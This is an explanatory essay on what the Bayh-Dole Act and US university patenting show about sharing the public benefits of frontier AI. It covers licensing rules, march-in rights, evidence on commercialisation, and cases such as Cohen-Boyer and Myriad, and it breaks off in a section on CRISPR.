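# What Bayh-Dole and university patenting teach about sharing the benefits of frontier AI

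## What is being compared, and what counts as public benefit?

The Bayh-Dole Act, a US law passed in 1980, lets universities, other nonprofit organisations and small businesses own the inventions they make with federal research money, patent them and license them to companies. Congress expected the public to gain because companies would turn more research into products. Federal agencies committed about $102 billion to basic and applied research in fiscal year 2023, including about $42 billion to universities and colleges, according to *Intellectual Property* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

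Some of the laboratories that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, began with a similar promise. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders and must put any surplus back into its purpose, and said its aim was to benefit humanity as a whole. OpenAI later raised money from investors, and its business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests against a public purpose named in its charter. Investors and staff hold most of the shares. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has been a public benefit corporation from the start and has also funded its growth with investors' money.

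In both cases an early contribution came in the public's name (taxes for university research, a charitable commitment for AI), and private parties came to own much of what followed. University patenting under the Bayh-Dole Act has gone on for more than four decades, so economists and lawyers have had time to check what the public received. The AI case is recent, and the Act does not govern it directly, because it covers only inventions that come out of federal funding and the leading AI companies pay for most of their work privately. Still, CSET's *Bayh-Dole Patent Trends* (2023), from a Georgetown University research centre, found that patents under the Act make up a larger share of AI patents than of US patents as a whole.

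### Patents, licences and the "pay twice" objection

A patent lets its owner stop anyone else from making, using or selling an invention for a fixed period, in the US generally 20 years from the application. After that, anyone may use the invention freely. A licence is the owner's permission to use a patented invention. An exclusive licence goes to one company, sometimes for a single field of use such as cancer treatment. The owner can grant non-exclusive licences to any number of companies.

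Most of the argument is about exclusivity. In *Public Research and Private Development* (1996), the law professor Rebecca Eisenberg set out the objection that the public seems to pay twice for the same invention, first through the taxes that funded the research and then through monopoly prices. The usual defence of patents is that nobody would bear the cost and risk of inventing if rivals could copy the result at once, but taxpayers have already borne both when the research is publicly funded.

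Defenders of private ownership answer that someone still has to refine the invention, test it, build a factory and find buyers, and that this can cost far more than the original research. A firm may refuse to spend that money if competitors can copy the finished product. How much this matters probably varies by industry. Eisenberg, who worked mainly on biomedical research, warned that her conclusions might be different in another field, because drug and biotechnology firms depend heavily on patents.

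### What held before 1980

The dispute over ownership went back at least to the 1940s, when Senator Harley Kilgore wanted the government to own the patents from research it paid for and open them to everyone. He considered anything else a giveaway to large corporations. Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, replied that companies would not join federal projects or develop the results unless they kept the rights. By 1979 Congress had still not chosen between these positions, and each agency wrote its own rules. Sampat's *Private Parts* (2003) recounts that the senators behind the new bill complained of more than 20 patent policies. Many agencies kept ownership or made universities petition for it one invention at a time.

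Universities mostly did not manage patents themselves. In 1912 the Berkeley chemist Frederick Cottrell founded a nonprofit, the Research Corporation, to manage his patents on a pollution-control device. Cottrell believed that manufacturers would not invest without some protection, and Congress heard the same argument nearly seventy years later. But he kept the patents away from his own university because he feared "growing commercialism and competition between institutions" and secrecy in science. Most major universities later signed agreements with the Research Corporation. Several, including Harvard and Yale, forbade patents on biomedical research until the 1970s.

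Federal practice had already loosened before the Act. From 1968 the health department (then the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare) offered standing agreements that let approved universities keep their inventions. Between 1969 and 1974 it also granted 90 percent of individual petitions to keep an invention, and by 1977 it had signed 72 standing agreements with universities and other nonprofits. Comparisons of the years before and after 1980 have to allow for the fact that government ownership was not strict in the earlier period.

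A threat to reverse that loosening prompted the law. In 1977 the department's lawyers worried that exclusive licences would raise the cost of health care, and a year-long review held up 30 petitions. Universities complained to Congress, and in September 1978 Senators Birch Bayh and Robert Dole introduced their bill. They confined it to nonprofits and small businesses, which weakened Kilgore's old objection about big corporations. A Senate aide told a journalist at the time that a bill covering everybody would never pass. The draft also required recipients to repay the government out of their earnings, but Congress dropped this recoupment clause before the final vote in late 1980.

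### From laboratory to licence

The Act applies to "subject inventions," those that a recipient of federal money conceives, or first gets to work in practice, while doing the funded research. A university's detailed duties come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard patent rights clauses*, which agencies write into their grants and contracts.

1. Researchers report an invention in writing to the university's patent staff, usually in its technology transfer office, which patents and licenses staff inventions. The university then has two months to disclose it to the funding agency.
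2. Within two years of that disclosure the university tells the agency whether it will keep ownership. Recipients of all kinds turned down about 21 percent of inventions in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, most often because they saw little commercial potential, according to GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2026).
3. If it keeps the invention, the university applies for a patent within a year. It must move sooner if someone has already published or sold the invention, because US law then allows only one year to file. The patent has to carry a notice that the government "has certain rights in the invention".
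4. The university licenses the patent, exclusively or not, and must make reasonable efforts to find small-business licensees. It may not transfer the patent itself without the agency's approval, except to an organisation that manages inventions.
5. The university shares the royalties with the inventor. Whatever remains after expenses must support research or education.

The section of the U.S. Code behind these clauses, *Disposition of rights*, does not set the inventor's percentage, so each university decides its own split. An agency can claim ownership if a university misses the deadlines or declines the invention. If the agency does not want it either, the inventor may ask for the rights.

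Eisenberg pointed out that at each stage in this sequence of choices, whoever wants a patent prevails over anyone who would rather leave the discovery free for all. Discoveries therefore enter the public domain mainly when everyone who could have patented them has declined to. An agency can depart from this arrangement in advance by finding "exceptional circumstances", but must then file a written justification with the Department of Commerce.

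### What the government keeps

Public funding gives the government some continuing rights. The simplest is a free, permanent and worldwide licence for the government's own use, which also covers companies working on its behalf. An agency could have a contractor build a patented sensor for the army without paying royalties to the university that invented it. This right does not directly help ordinary customers who want a cheaper version.

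Bayh-Dole also favors American manufacturing. A university may give a company the exclusive right to use or sell an invention in the US only if the company agrees to make the resulting products substantially in the US. The funding agency can waive this condition if the owner has tried and failed to find a willing domestic manufacturer, or if domestic production is not commercially feasible.

Agencies may ask for yearly reports on whether anyone is using an invention and what royalties it has earned. The statute treats these reports as confidential business information, exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Outside researchers therefore can't see the best records of what became of publicly funded inventions, and have to work from patents, surveys and universities' own figures.

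The strongest power is march-in rights. The agency that funded the research can require the patent owner, or a company with an exclusive licence, to license the invention to someone else on reasonable terms. If the owner refuses, the agency can grant the licence itself. The U.S. Code's *March-in rights* section allows this only when at least one of four conditions holds:

1. In a given field of use, the owner has made no effective effort to bring the invention to "practical application", or is unlikely to make one reasonably soon.
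2. Action is necessary to "alleviate health or safety needs" that the owner and its licensees do not reasonably satisfy.
3. Action is necessary to meet requirements for public use that federal regulations specify and that the owner and its licensees do not reasonably satisfy.
4. The owner has neither obtained the agreement on US manufacture nor had it waived, or an exclusive licensee is in breach of that agreement.

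None of these mentions price. The argument that price counts rests on the definition of "practical application" in the U.S. Code (2012), which requires that an invention's benefits be "available to the public on reasonable terms". On one reading, a very high price is not a reasonable term. On the other, a company meets its duty by putting the product on the market and keeping it there.

Appeals can delay march-in. An owner or licensee who loses has 60 days to appeal to the US Court of Federal Claims. If the agency acted because of non-use or a public-use regulation, its order does not take effect until the appeals are over. The statute does not automatically pause orders based on health and safety needs or breaches of the manufacturing rule. No court has interpreted the four conditions, because no agency has marched in.

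### The extension to large companies

The limits that helped the bill pass Congress did not last. In the memorandum *Government Patent Policy*, President Reagan (1983) told federal agencies to treat all contractors the same as small firms and nonprofits, as far as the law allowed. For awards outside the Act, he also let agencies waive the government's rights, for example when needed to attract a uniquely qualified company.

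Congress confirmed the wider policy in 1984 but took back part of the waiver. The amended U.S. Code requires every funding agreement, including those with large corporations, to give the government a free licence and march-in rights. The amendments also removed the original bill's time limits on exclusive licences to larger companies, which were five years from commercial sale or eight years from the date of the licence. The duties to share royalties with inventors and to spend the rest on research or education still apply only to nonprofits, so a large company can keep the profit from an invention made with federal money.

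### Five measures of public benefit

Congress stated several purposes in the opening section of the Act, and they can conflict. It wanted companies to use the inventions, and it wanted free competition "without unduly encumbering future research and discovery", a phrase it added only in 2000. It also wanted to protect the public against "nonuse or unreasonable use". A single verdict on whether the Act "worked" would hide these differences, so it helps to ask five separate questions, which apply equally to AI models and university patents.

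One measure of public benefit is whether inventions come into use. Counts of patents and licences are weak evidence of this, because a company can license an invention and then shelve it. A product on sale or a method in regular use is better evidence, together with some reason to think that the invention would not have come into use without private ownership.

Public benefit also depends on whether others can build on a result. Follow-on research, meaning the later research and products that do so, may suffer if scientists need permission to use the result. According to Eisenberg, Congress examined the "pay twice" objection in some detail before 1980 but largely overlooked the effect on follow-on research. With AI, that research depends heavily on whether outside researchers can inspect, test and adapt a model or only send it questions.

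Can people obtain the result, and can they afford it? The answers can differ. A medicine may be in every pharmacy at a price many patients cannot pay, and a cheap AI service may be unavailable in some countries.

The statement of purposes does not specify who should receive the income. Under the statute, royalties go to inventors and universities, and taxpayers have no general claim to a share. A narrow exception applies to government-owned laboratories run by contractors. Once a laboratory's net royalties pass 5 percent of its annual budget, 15 percent of the excess goes to the Treasury. For an AI company, the equivalent facts are who owns the stock and whether anyone else has a right to part of the profits.

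Control over decisions includes the power to choose whom to license, what to charge and what to hold back, and the power, if anyone has it, to overrule those choices. Under the Bayh-Dole Act, the funding agency can overrule them, and other people can only petition the agency. In a public benefit corporation, the directors weigh the competing interests, and shareholders elect the directors unless the charter provides otherwise.

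The prostate cancer drug Xtandi did well on use but badly on affordability. Three of its patents came from University of California research funded by federal health and defence grants, and it became an approved medicine that doctors prescribe across the country. But a year's treatment could cost an uninsured patient as much as $178,000. Between 2016 and 2021, petitioners asked the health and defence departments several times to march in, arguing that such a price was not a reasonable term. Both departments declined. One reason the health department gave in its March 2023 decision was that the drug was already widely available to the public.

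## Did university ownership bring more publicly funded inventions into use?

Supporters of the Bayh-Dole bill relied heavily on the statistic that in 1976 the federal government owned about 28,000 patents and had licensed fewer than 5 percent of them. Witnesses told Congress that useful inventions were going to waste in government hands, and that universities and small firms would do better with them. Supporters cited the number again in the 1980s when they wanted to extend the law. It still circulates, and Palmer (2026) repeated it in *Commercialized Federal Research Has Generated Trillions, Study Finds*, a news item on the law's economic effects.

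### What the 28,000 patents were

Eisenberg re-examined the table behind the figure and found that 17,632 of the 28,021 patents on the government's list, or 63 percent, came from Defense Department research. That department generally let its contractors keep their inventions, so most of the patents it held were ones the inventing company had already turned down. It had licensed 282 of its patents, fewer than 2 percent. The health department, which was more reluctant to give up ownership, held only 325 patents but had licensed 75 of them, or 23 percent. In 1980, before the vote, Jordan Baruch, an assistant secretary of commerce, told Congress that the government's portfolio consisted largely of patents that contractors had not found useful even for their own business.

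Licences are also a poor measure of use. Harbridge House, a consulting firm that reported on government patents in 1968, acknowledged in a footnote that companies could use government-owned inventions without a formal licence, and that more were therefore probably in use than the records showed. It had no data on how many more. There was also no record of how many unpatented results industry had picked up from journals and conferences.

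Supporters drew a second argument from the Harbridge House study, which found that companies used inventions more often when contractors owned them than when agencies did. But a contractor will usually keep the inventions it means to use and let the others go. Sampat adds that 83 percent of the patents in that sample came from defence research, and that private companies, not universities, had done most of the work behind both sets of figures. The statistics were therefore weak evidence about university inventions.

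Supporters had better evidence from medicinal chemistry. Until 1962, drug companies routinely provided free testing of compounds that university chemists had made with federal health grants. The health department then required the companies to sign agreements not to patent anything that came out of the tests. Companies stopped testing because they feared losing rights to their in-house research as well. The Bayh-Dole Coalition's *Digital Library*, a history of the law by its supporters, recounts that federal auditors found hundreds of compounds untested in 1968. It also cites the department's patent counsel, Norman Latker, who told a House subcommittee in 1977 that no drug had come from inventions made with federal health funding that the government had taken over.

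This evidence does concern universities, and it shows that a bad ownership rule can stop useful work. But it comes from one industry, and the rule put the companies' own patents at risk, which government ownership doesn't have to do. The department had also begun to fix the problem in 1968 with its standing agreements.

### Three universities before and after 1980

If a lack of private ownership had been holding university inventions back, they should have moved into industry faster once the law changed. University patenting did grow. *Numbers, Quality, and Entry* (Mowery and Ziedonis, 2001) reports that the 100 universities that spent the most on research received 196 patents in 1979, 408 in 1984 and 1,004 in 1989. The number of universities with a technology transfer office rose from 25 in 1980 to 200 in 1990.

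Between 1975 and 1990, university patents per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending rose from 57 to 96, while the figure for the whole country fell from 780 to 429. The increase therefore reflected a change at universities in particular, not a general boom in patenting.

It is harder to tell whether the Act caused the change. *The growth of patenting and licensing by U.S. universities* (Mowery, Nelson and colleagues, 2001) compares three leading institutions. The University of California and Stanford had run patent programmes for years before the Act, but Columbia had not. It forbade patents on medical inventions until 1975, held fewer than ten patents dating from 1975 to 1980, and adopted a new policy on 1 July 1981, the day the Act took effect. If the Act was decisive, California and Stanford should show a break in trend after 1980, and Columbia should look different from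 both.

The researchers counted the invention disclosures staff filed with each university. At California, the yearly average rose from 140 in 1975–1979 to 237 in 1984–1988, but the largest single-year jump came between 1978 and 1979, before Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act. Stanford's average doubled, from 74 to 149, and the timing there fits the Act somewhat better, with a jump between 1979 and 1980.

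Biomedical research explains much of the growth at both universities. Its share of California's disclosures rose from 33 percent in the earlier period to 60 percent in the later one, and the rise began in the mid-1970s. Federal spending on molecular biology had been growing since the 1960s, and President Nixon's "War on Cancer" increased it further. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that a living organism could be patented, and in 1982 Congress's new appeals court for patent cases opened and soon began to favor patent owners. Mowery and Ziedonis concluded that much of the increase in biomedical patenting at the two universities would have happened without the Act. Columbia's portfolio ended up much like theirs, dominated by a few biomedical inventions.

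What changed more clearly was how hard the universities tried to sell. Mowery and Ziedonis followed inventions from disclosure to income:

| | 1975–1979 | 1984–1988 |
|---|---|---|
| California: disclosures that led to a patent application | 24% | 31% |
| California: applications that became patents | 62% | 44% |
| California: patents that found a licensee | 25% | 35% |
| Stanford: patents that found a licensee | 63% | 64% |
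| California: licences that earned any income | 84% | 47% |
| Stanford: licences that earned any income (software excluded) | 90% | 76% |

California patented more of the inventions its staff reported and licensed more of its patents, but a smaller share of the licences earned income. If each licensed patent had one licence, these percentages imply about four income-earning inventions a year in the late 1970s and about five in the mid-1980s, although disclosures had risen by roughly 70 percent. This crude calculation ignores how much each licence earned, and, as Mowery and Ziedonis point out, an extra licence can be worth signing even if it lowers the average. Still, patents clearly grew much faster than the number of inventions that a company paid to use.

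Comparing the years before and after a law is a weak test of its effect when so much else changed at the same time. Many universities also had standing agreements in the 1970s, and the Bayh-Dole Coalition objects that critics who point to growth before 1980 are describing the success of the Act's predecessor. This is a fair point, and the debate often confuses the effect of the law with the effect of university ownership. The 1980 law may have added little at universities that already had such agreements, but university ownership may still have helped. The three-university comparison is good evidence on the law but weaker evidence on ownership, because it includes no university whose inventions stayed under government ownership throughout.

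### Would industry have used the inventions anyway?

Some of the most profitable university patents covered methods that companies were already using. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California developed a way to splice DNA, which they disclosed in 1974, and it became the most profitable invention that either university had licensed. Niels Reimers, who ran the licensing programme, later said that "whether we licensed it or not, commercialization of recombinant DNA was going forward", and called the licence in effect a tax. Firms also took up a method of inserting genes into cells soon after Richard Axel's group at Columbia published it, before any patent existed. Columbia later threatened to sue firms that would not license its patent on the method. Sampat estimated that the two patents together brought in close to 15 percent of all the royalties that US research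 universities had earned since the Act.

Reimers did not think patents were always a tax. In 1978 he wrote to the attorney general that, with rare exceptions, Stanford could persuade companies to develop an invention at their own risk only by offering exclusive rights. Patents can be a tax on some inventions and necessary for others because inventions differ in how much work they still need when they leave the laboratory. A method that any competent biologist can copy from a journal article will spread without an owner, but a chemical that needs years of trials may not come into use unless someone holds the rights to it.

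Patents are also only one way that university research reaches industry. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2002) surveyed research managers in US manufacturing firms. In most industries, the managers ranked publications, conferences and informal conversation as the most important ways of learning from university research, with patents and licences near the bottom. Drug companies valued patents and licences more than others did. Agrawal and Henderson (2002) asked staff in two large units of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who estimated that patents accounted for 7 percent of the knowledge they transferred to industry. These are opinions, and they don't measure economic value, since one patented drug could be worth more than a thousand conference papers. But they suggest that a count of licences will miss most of the knowledge that universities pass to industry.

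### Did the patents get worse?

Another line of research asked whether universities, once they could patent freely, began to patent weaker inventions. Economists judge this by citations. A US patent lists the earlier patents that it builds on, so the number of later patents that cite it gives a rough idea of its influence. Researchers call this number the patent's "importance". Its "generality" depends on how widely the citations spread across fields:

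generality = 1 − Σ (share of citations from each patent class)²

If all the citations come from one class, the score is 0. If they come equally from four classes, it is 1 − 4 × (¼)², or 0.75.

Rebecca Henderson, Adam Jaffe and Manuel Trajtenberg reported in 1998 that university patents became less important and less general after the Act, relative to other US patents. The result quickly entered the policy debate because it suggested that universities were pursuing income and patenting many minor inventions.

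Mowery and Ziedonis looked for the same fall at California and Stanford. They matched each university's patents with non-university patents from the same technical classes and counted citations in the six years after issue. Relative to the matched patents, citations to California's and Stanford's patents did not fall after 1980. The weaker patents came mostly from universities that had patented little or nothing before the Act, so inexperience seemed a better explanation than a change in the kind of research scientists did.

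*Changes in university patent quality after the Bayh-Dole act* (Sampat, Mowery and Ziedonis, 2003) later repeated the test with citations from a longer period, and the decline disappeared. Citations to the newer university patents were arriving later than before, so an early count would be lower even if the eventual total was about the same. The six-year limit in the earlier work may have exaggerated the newcomers' weakness for the same reason.

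So there is little reason to think the Act lowered the quality of university patents. But that does not show that more inventions reached the public, because other inventors can cite a patent that no company ever turns into a product.

### What happened when Norway took ownership from professors

Norway provided a cleaner test because it changed the rule for all its universities at once. Until the end of 2002, Norwegian academics had the "professor's privilege", which meant they owned whatever they invented, even though a university paid their salaries. From January 2003 the university could claim the invention, and the professor's share of the returns fell from all of them to about a third. This is close to the usual American arrangement.

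Hvide and Jones (2018) used national records on workers, companies and patents to compare university researchers with other Norwegians over the same years, so that they would not mistake an economy-wide slump for an effect of the reform. After the reform, the rates at which university researchers started companies and took out patents both fell by about 50 percent. Measures of the quality of the start-ups and patents also fell, so the universities had not simply weeded out poor ideas.

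The likely reason is that an invention needs its inventor's work long after the discovery. Suppose a chemist expects a new company to bring in 900,000 kroner and would want at least 500,000 for the evenings and weekends it would take. She would start the company if she owned all of it, but not if her share were a third, because she would get only 300,000. The university, which holds the other two-thirds, now has a reason to help, but its patent office can't easily replace someone who understands the chemistry. In Norway the universities' extra effort evidently did not make up for what the professors stopped doing.

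Norway's experience shows that a university can be the wrong owner of an invention if its share discourages the person whose work matters most. Supporters of the Bayh-Dole Act usually praise university ownership by comparing it with government ownership, under which neither the inventor nor the university had much to gain. Congress accepted in 1980 that incentives drive development, but the same argument could as easily have led it to give inventions to the scientists.

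American practice before 1980 was fairly similar. Many universities left patents to their staff. Even after the Act, Stanford, one of the most successful licensors, did not fully insist on ownership until 1994, when it made the transfer compulsory. For most of the licensing office's first quarter-century, staff could choose whether to bring an invention to it.

The Norwegian study is probably the strongest single piece of evidence on who should own a university invention, because the reform changed one rule at a known date and there was a comparison group. But Norway is small, and its universities were new to licensing, so more experienced offices might have done better. Hvide and Jones counted companies and patents, and some ideas that no longer led to either may have reached industry through publications or consulting. When a professor does not file a patent, the discovery may also be free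 for everyone to use. The study did not include government ownership, so it does not show whether the American law improved on what came before.

### The trillion-dollar totals

Supporters of the Act usually point to much larger numbers. Bio.News' *Bayh-Dole at 45*, an article from the biotechnology industry's trade association, says that between 1996 and 2020 the Act increased US economic output by up to $1.9 trillion, supported 6.5 million jobs and encouraged 19,000 start-ups. The figures come from the Bayh-Dole Coalition, which campaigns to protect the law. Rothwell's *From Discovery to Impact* gives the full range for the output figure as over $1 trillion to $1.9 trillion.

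The coalition published an update in September 2026. According to Palmer, it put the contribution for 2021 to 2025 at as much as $577 billion of output and more than one million jobs, and the total since 1996 at $3.3 trillion. Adding the $577 billion to the earlier upper estimate gives only about $2.5 trillion, so the remaining $0.8 trillion must come from different prices, data or assumptions rather than new inventions.

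IIPLA's *Bayh-Dole Act Spurs Trillions in U.S. Economic Growth Through Academic Patent Licensing* describes an earlier edition from the same trade association and the Association of University Technology Managers, which surveys universities about their licences. Estimates of this kind usually start with the royalties that universities report and work backwards to the sales of the licensed products. If universities received $100 million and the average royalty was 5 percent of sales, the products must have sold for $2 billion. At 2 percent, the figure would be $5 billion. Economists then use an input-output model, a table of how much each industry buys from the others, to add what the sellers bought from their suppliers, what the suppliers bought in turn, and sometimes what all the workers spent from their wages.

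The result depends heavily on the assumed royalty rate, which few outsiders can check because licence terms are mostly private. Gross output also counts some value more than once. For example, a chemical's value is counted when its maker sells it and again in the price of the finished drug. The contribution to gross domestic product, which avoids this double counting, was $288 billion in the 2026 update, half the output figure. Such models also usually count each year of work as a job, so a post that lasts ten years counts as ten jobs. Some of the people in those posts would have found other work without them.

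The totals still give a rough idea of how much business now passes through university licences, and the coalition's report, which relies on self-reported data, says that it probably underestimates the amount. But they don't measure what Congress asked about, because the calculation counts every dollar of sales as a contribution, as if nothing would have taken its place. To find the effect of the law, one would have to subtract sales of inventions that industry would have used anyway (DNA splicing, for example), sales that new products took from older ones, and sales of inventions that universities would have licensed under the agreements they already had. One would also have to separate the effect of the ownership rule from that of the research money, since taxpayers would have paid for most of the discoveries under either system. The input-output table contains no information about any of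 these.

The update also reports that the annual number of patents on federally supported inventions has grown more than 70-fold since 1980. Some of this growth may reflect better labelling. Many older patents from public research are hard to identify because, before the Act, agencies did not consistently require patents to mention federal support, and the Defense Department let contractors own the patents on their inventions.

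### Which inventions owners decline today

The best recent figures on what happens to publicly funded inventions come from an April 2026 GAO audit. It covered about 50,000 inventions that universities, companies and other funding recipients reported to 30 agencies in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Recipients declined ownership of about 21 percent, kept 56 percent and were still deciding on 18 percent. The remaining 5 percent were biological materials or research tools that they did not plan to patent.

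In 72 percent of refusals, the recipient gave low commercial potential as the reason. In another 10 percent, the recipient thought it could not patent the invention. Lack of money explained fewer than 1 percent. University staff told the auditors that they often judge commercial potential by whether they can find a licensee, and that they sometimes ask for more time to look for one before committing.

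The refusal rate was 27 percent for 2020 inventions and 13 percent for 2024 inventions, but most of that fall is probably an illusion similar to the one in the citation studies. Recipients had not yet decided on 38 percent of the 2024 inventions, compared with 8 percent of the 2020 inventions, and some of these will end up as refusals.

Small companies declined ownership of only 8 percent of their inventions, compared with 23 percent for nonprofits and 28 percent for large companies. A small company may exist to develop the one technology it has invented, as the co-founder of one firm explained to the auditors. A large university has hundreds of inventions to choose from and staff who can tell which ones are unlikely to sell.

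These refusals look much like the ones that filled the government's portfolio before 1980. If the agencies took over every invention that universities and companies turned down, they would again own thousands of patents with hardly any licensees, and the low licensing rate would again be weak evidence of how well the government manages inventions.

Even under private ownership, most publicly funded inventions in the Energy Department's records have no licensee. Department officials told GAO that about 11 percent of the inventions in their reporting data had a licensee and about 2 percent had reached the market. These figures are only loosely comparable with the 1976 figure of under 5 percent, because they cover one department, include some recent inventions, and use a different base.

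## When does an exclusive licence help an invention reach the public?

When a company is interested in a university's invention, the university has to decide whether to license it exclusively to that company. The usual reason for doing so is that companies may refuse to pay for development if competitors can copy the result. Failed products make the problem worse, because the developer has to recover their cost from the successful ones, while a rival can copy only the successes and sell them for less.

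### A worked example

Suppose a university owns a compound that might become a medicine. A company would have to spend $50 million developing it, with a 10 percent chance of success. If the medicine works, the company would earn $800 million as the only seller, or $200 million if rivals can sell copies. These figures are hypothetical, and the earnings are after manufacturing costs. The company's expected profit is the chance of success times the earnings, minus the development cost. The second row of the table shows the same calculation for an invention that needs only $1 million of development.

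| Development cost | Expected profit with exclusivity | Expected profit without exclusivity |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% × $800m − $50m = $30 million | 10% × $200m − $50m = −$30 million |
| $1 million | 10% × $800m − $1m = $79 million | 10% × $200m − $1m = $19 million |

If development costs $50 million, the company will develop the medicine only with exclusive rights. If it costs $1 million, the company will go ahead either way. In that case, exclusivity raises the company's expected profit by $60 million and makes buyers pay a monopoly price, without making patients any more likely to get the medicine.

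Without exclusivity the company will spend up to $20 million on development (10 percent of $200 million), and with exclusivity up to $80 million. So an exclusive licence changes the decision only when development costs between $20 million and $80 million. Below that range exclusivity is unnecessary, and above it no company will develop the medicine without a subsidy.

A company that needs exclusivity may not need all of it. In the $50 million case, the company breaks even when a success brings in $500 million. That leaves $300 million that the university could use for royalties, a shorter exclusive period or limits on price.

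Real decisions are harder because nobody knows the numbers in advance, and the company has a reason to overstate its costs. It may also be able to patent its own improvements, and US law keeps generic copies of a new drug off the market for several years whether or not a patent covers it. Both protections raise what the company could earn without an exclusive licence from the university.

An exclusive licence also makes the invention depend on one company's judgment. If three companies tried different approaches, each with an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 27 percent. This matters most for inventions that are cheap to develop, because several companies would then be willing to try.

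### How unfinished university inventions are

*Proofs and Prototypes for Sale* (Jensen and Thursby, 2001) provides the best-known evidence that most university inventions need a lot of further work. Jensen and Thursby surveyed licensing staff at 62 US research universities about inventions from fiscal years 1991 to 1995. Those universities signed about 70 percent of the licences that members of the main association of university licensing offices reported for the period. Federal money funded the research behind 63 percent of the inventions.

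When companies licensed the inventions, 48 percent were only a proof of concept, with no prototype, and another 29 percent had only a laboratory-scale prototype. Licensing staff knew that manufacture was feasible for 8 percent. Only 12 percent were ready to use, and most of these were software or materials for laboratory work. Staff thought 71 percent of the inventions would succeed commercially only if the inventor kept working on them with the company.

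Only 22 percent of licences attracted more than one bidder, and 61 percent of the inventions researchers had reported had no licence. Stanford's Office of Technology Licensing warns the university's inventors that success is largely outside its control, because the licensee has to invest heavily and take technical and market risks. A university with one interested company is in a weak position to refuse exclusivity. About three-quarters of the licensed inventions in Jensen and Thursby's survey had an exclusive licence, either for all uses or for a single field.

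The survey is limited evidence for exclusivity. Its respondents license inventions for a living and may have been inclined to think that inventions need their help. They also reported how finished an invention was, not how much it would cost to finish. Finishing a laboratory prototype could cost $1 million or $50 million.

### Why the inventor's pay depends on success

Jensen and Thursby also worked out what kind of contract would persuade the inventor to do the remaining work. A university can't easily check how hard a professor works on a company's product, and by the time the invention is licensed, she has usually finished the part that interested her as a scientist.

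In the model, the company pays a fixed fee when it signs the licence. The inventor then chooses how much effort to put in, and more effort raises the chance of success. Next, the company either drops the project or pays to bring it to market. If the product succeeds, the company pays a royalty on each unit it sells.

Suppose the inventor receives 40 percent of the licence income, the average in the survey. A fixed fee of $100,000 gives her $40,000 whether or not she does more work, so it gives her no reason to do any. Suppose the licence also pays royalties, which would total $2 million if the product succeeded, and her share of them would be $800,000. If her work raises the chance of success from zero to 10 percent, it earns her $80,000 on average, and she will do it if she values her time at less than that.

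More generally, an inventor who is indifferent to risk chooses her effort *e* to maximise

p(e) × α × R − V(e)

Here p(e) is the chance of success, α is her share of the income, R is the total royalty from a success, and V(e) is the burden of her effort. Without royalties, R is zero, so effort brings her only the burden and her best choice is to do nothing. Research funding from the company alone does not solve this, because she gets it whatever the outcome.

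Royalties make each unit more expensive for the company to sell, so it produces less. Shares in the company give the inventor a stake in its success without reducing production. In the survey, 84 percent of licences included royalties and 23 percent included shares.

The model fits what happened in Norway, where academics started fewer companies once their share of the returns fell to about a third. Jensen and Thursby present their findings as support for the Bayh-Dole Act, but their model assumes a single licensee and does not compare this with licensing several companies. They also note that the university would not need a patent to sell such a licence, because the company could not develop the invention without the inventor. Their findings support paying inventors for success more directly than they support keeping rivals out.

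### Cohen-Boyer: one method, 468 licensees

The Cohen-Boyer method of splicing DNA was also far from the market when companies licensed it. Stanford's Niels Reimers saw its importance from the beginning, but according to Jensen and Thursby, people thought commercial uses were decades away. Stanford nevertheless licensed the patents non-exclusively, for itself and the University of California.

Stanford offered standard terms to any company: $10,000 to sign, $10,000 a year, and a royalty of 1 percent or less on sales of finished medicines. While the application was pending, Stanford also opened its normally confidential file at the patent office so that companies could judge the strength of the claims. By the end of 2001, 468 companies had taken licences, including large drug makers such as Merck and Lilly and many small biotechnology firms, and the two universities had received $255 million.

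The method did not need an exclusive licence because a company could start using it cheaply. The expensive work came later, in developing particular products. A company making human insulin in bacteria, for example, had to pay for a factory and clinical trials, but it could protect that spending with patents on its own product and process. An exclusive licence for the whole method would have let one company decide which of hundreds of possible products anyone could make.

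IPWatchdog's *Universities* (2018) disputes Reimers's view that industry would have adopted the method anyway. The article, on a website that generally favours strong patent rights, says many people credit Cohen-Boyer with starting the US biotechnology industry. But the method could deserve that credit even if the patents don't. Boyer's own company, Genentech, was already four years old when the patent office granted the first patent in December 1980.

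### Myriad and the breast cancer genes

Myriad Genetics held exclusive rights to genetic testing that other laboratories could already do. In 1994 a team from the University of Utah, its spin-off Myriad and a federal health institute published the sequence of BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Public grants had paid for part of the research. Patents on BRCA1 and a second gene, BRCA2, gave Myriad control of testing in the United States.

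University and hospital laboratories could run the tests with ordinary equipment, and some already did. In the late 1990s Myriad sent legal warnings to several of them, including one at the University of Pennsylvania, which then stopped testing patients for the mutations. In its defence, Myriad said it had invested about $500 million over 17 years and had persuaded doctors and insurers to adopt the test. The worked example should include the cost of building a market, but the laboratories that Myriad stopped had been willing to offer the test without exclusive rights.

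Patients also had no alternative if Myriad's test missed a mutation. In 2006 Tom Walsh and colleagues reported in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* on 300 high-risk families whose commercial tests had found no mutation. In 12 percent of the families, they found large deletions or duplications in BRCA1 or BRCA2 that the standard test could not detect.

On 13 June 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that isolating a natural stretch of DNA does not make it patentable, although companies may still patent DNA made in the laboratory with the non-coding parts removed. Within a day, competitors announced their own tests, including one for $995, when Myriad charged more than $3,000.

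Competitors' quick entry is good evidence that by 2013 no company needed exclusive rights to offer the test. It is weaker evidence about 1996, when Myriad began selling the test, because by 2013 sequencing had become much cheaper and doctors and insurers already accepted the test.

### CRISPR and surrogate licensing

CRISPR gene editing cuts DNA at a chosen point, using a protein guided there by a short strand of RNA. Jennifer Doudna of the University of California, Berkeley, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues described the method in 2012. Feng Zhang of the Broad Institute, a research centre linked to MIT and Harvard, soon reported using it in human cells. Like gene splicing, it is a general method that many laboratories can use cheaply.

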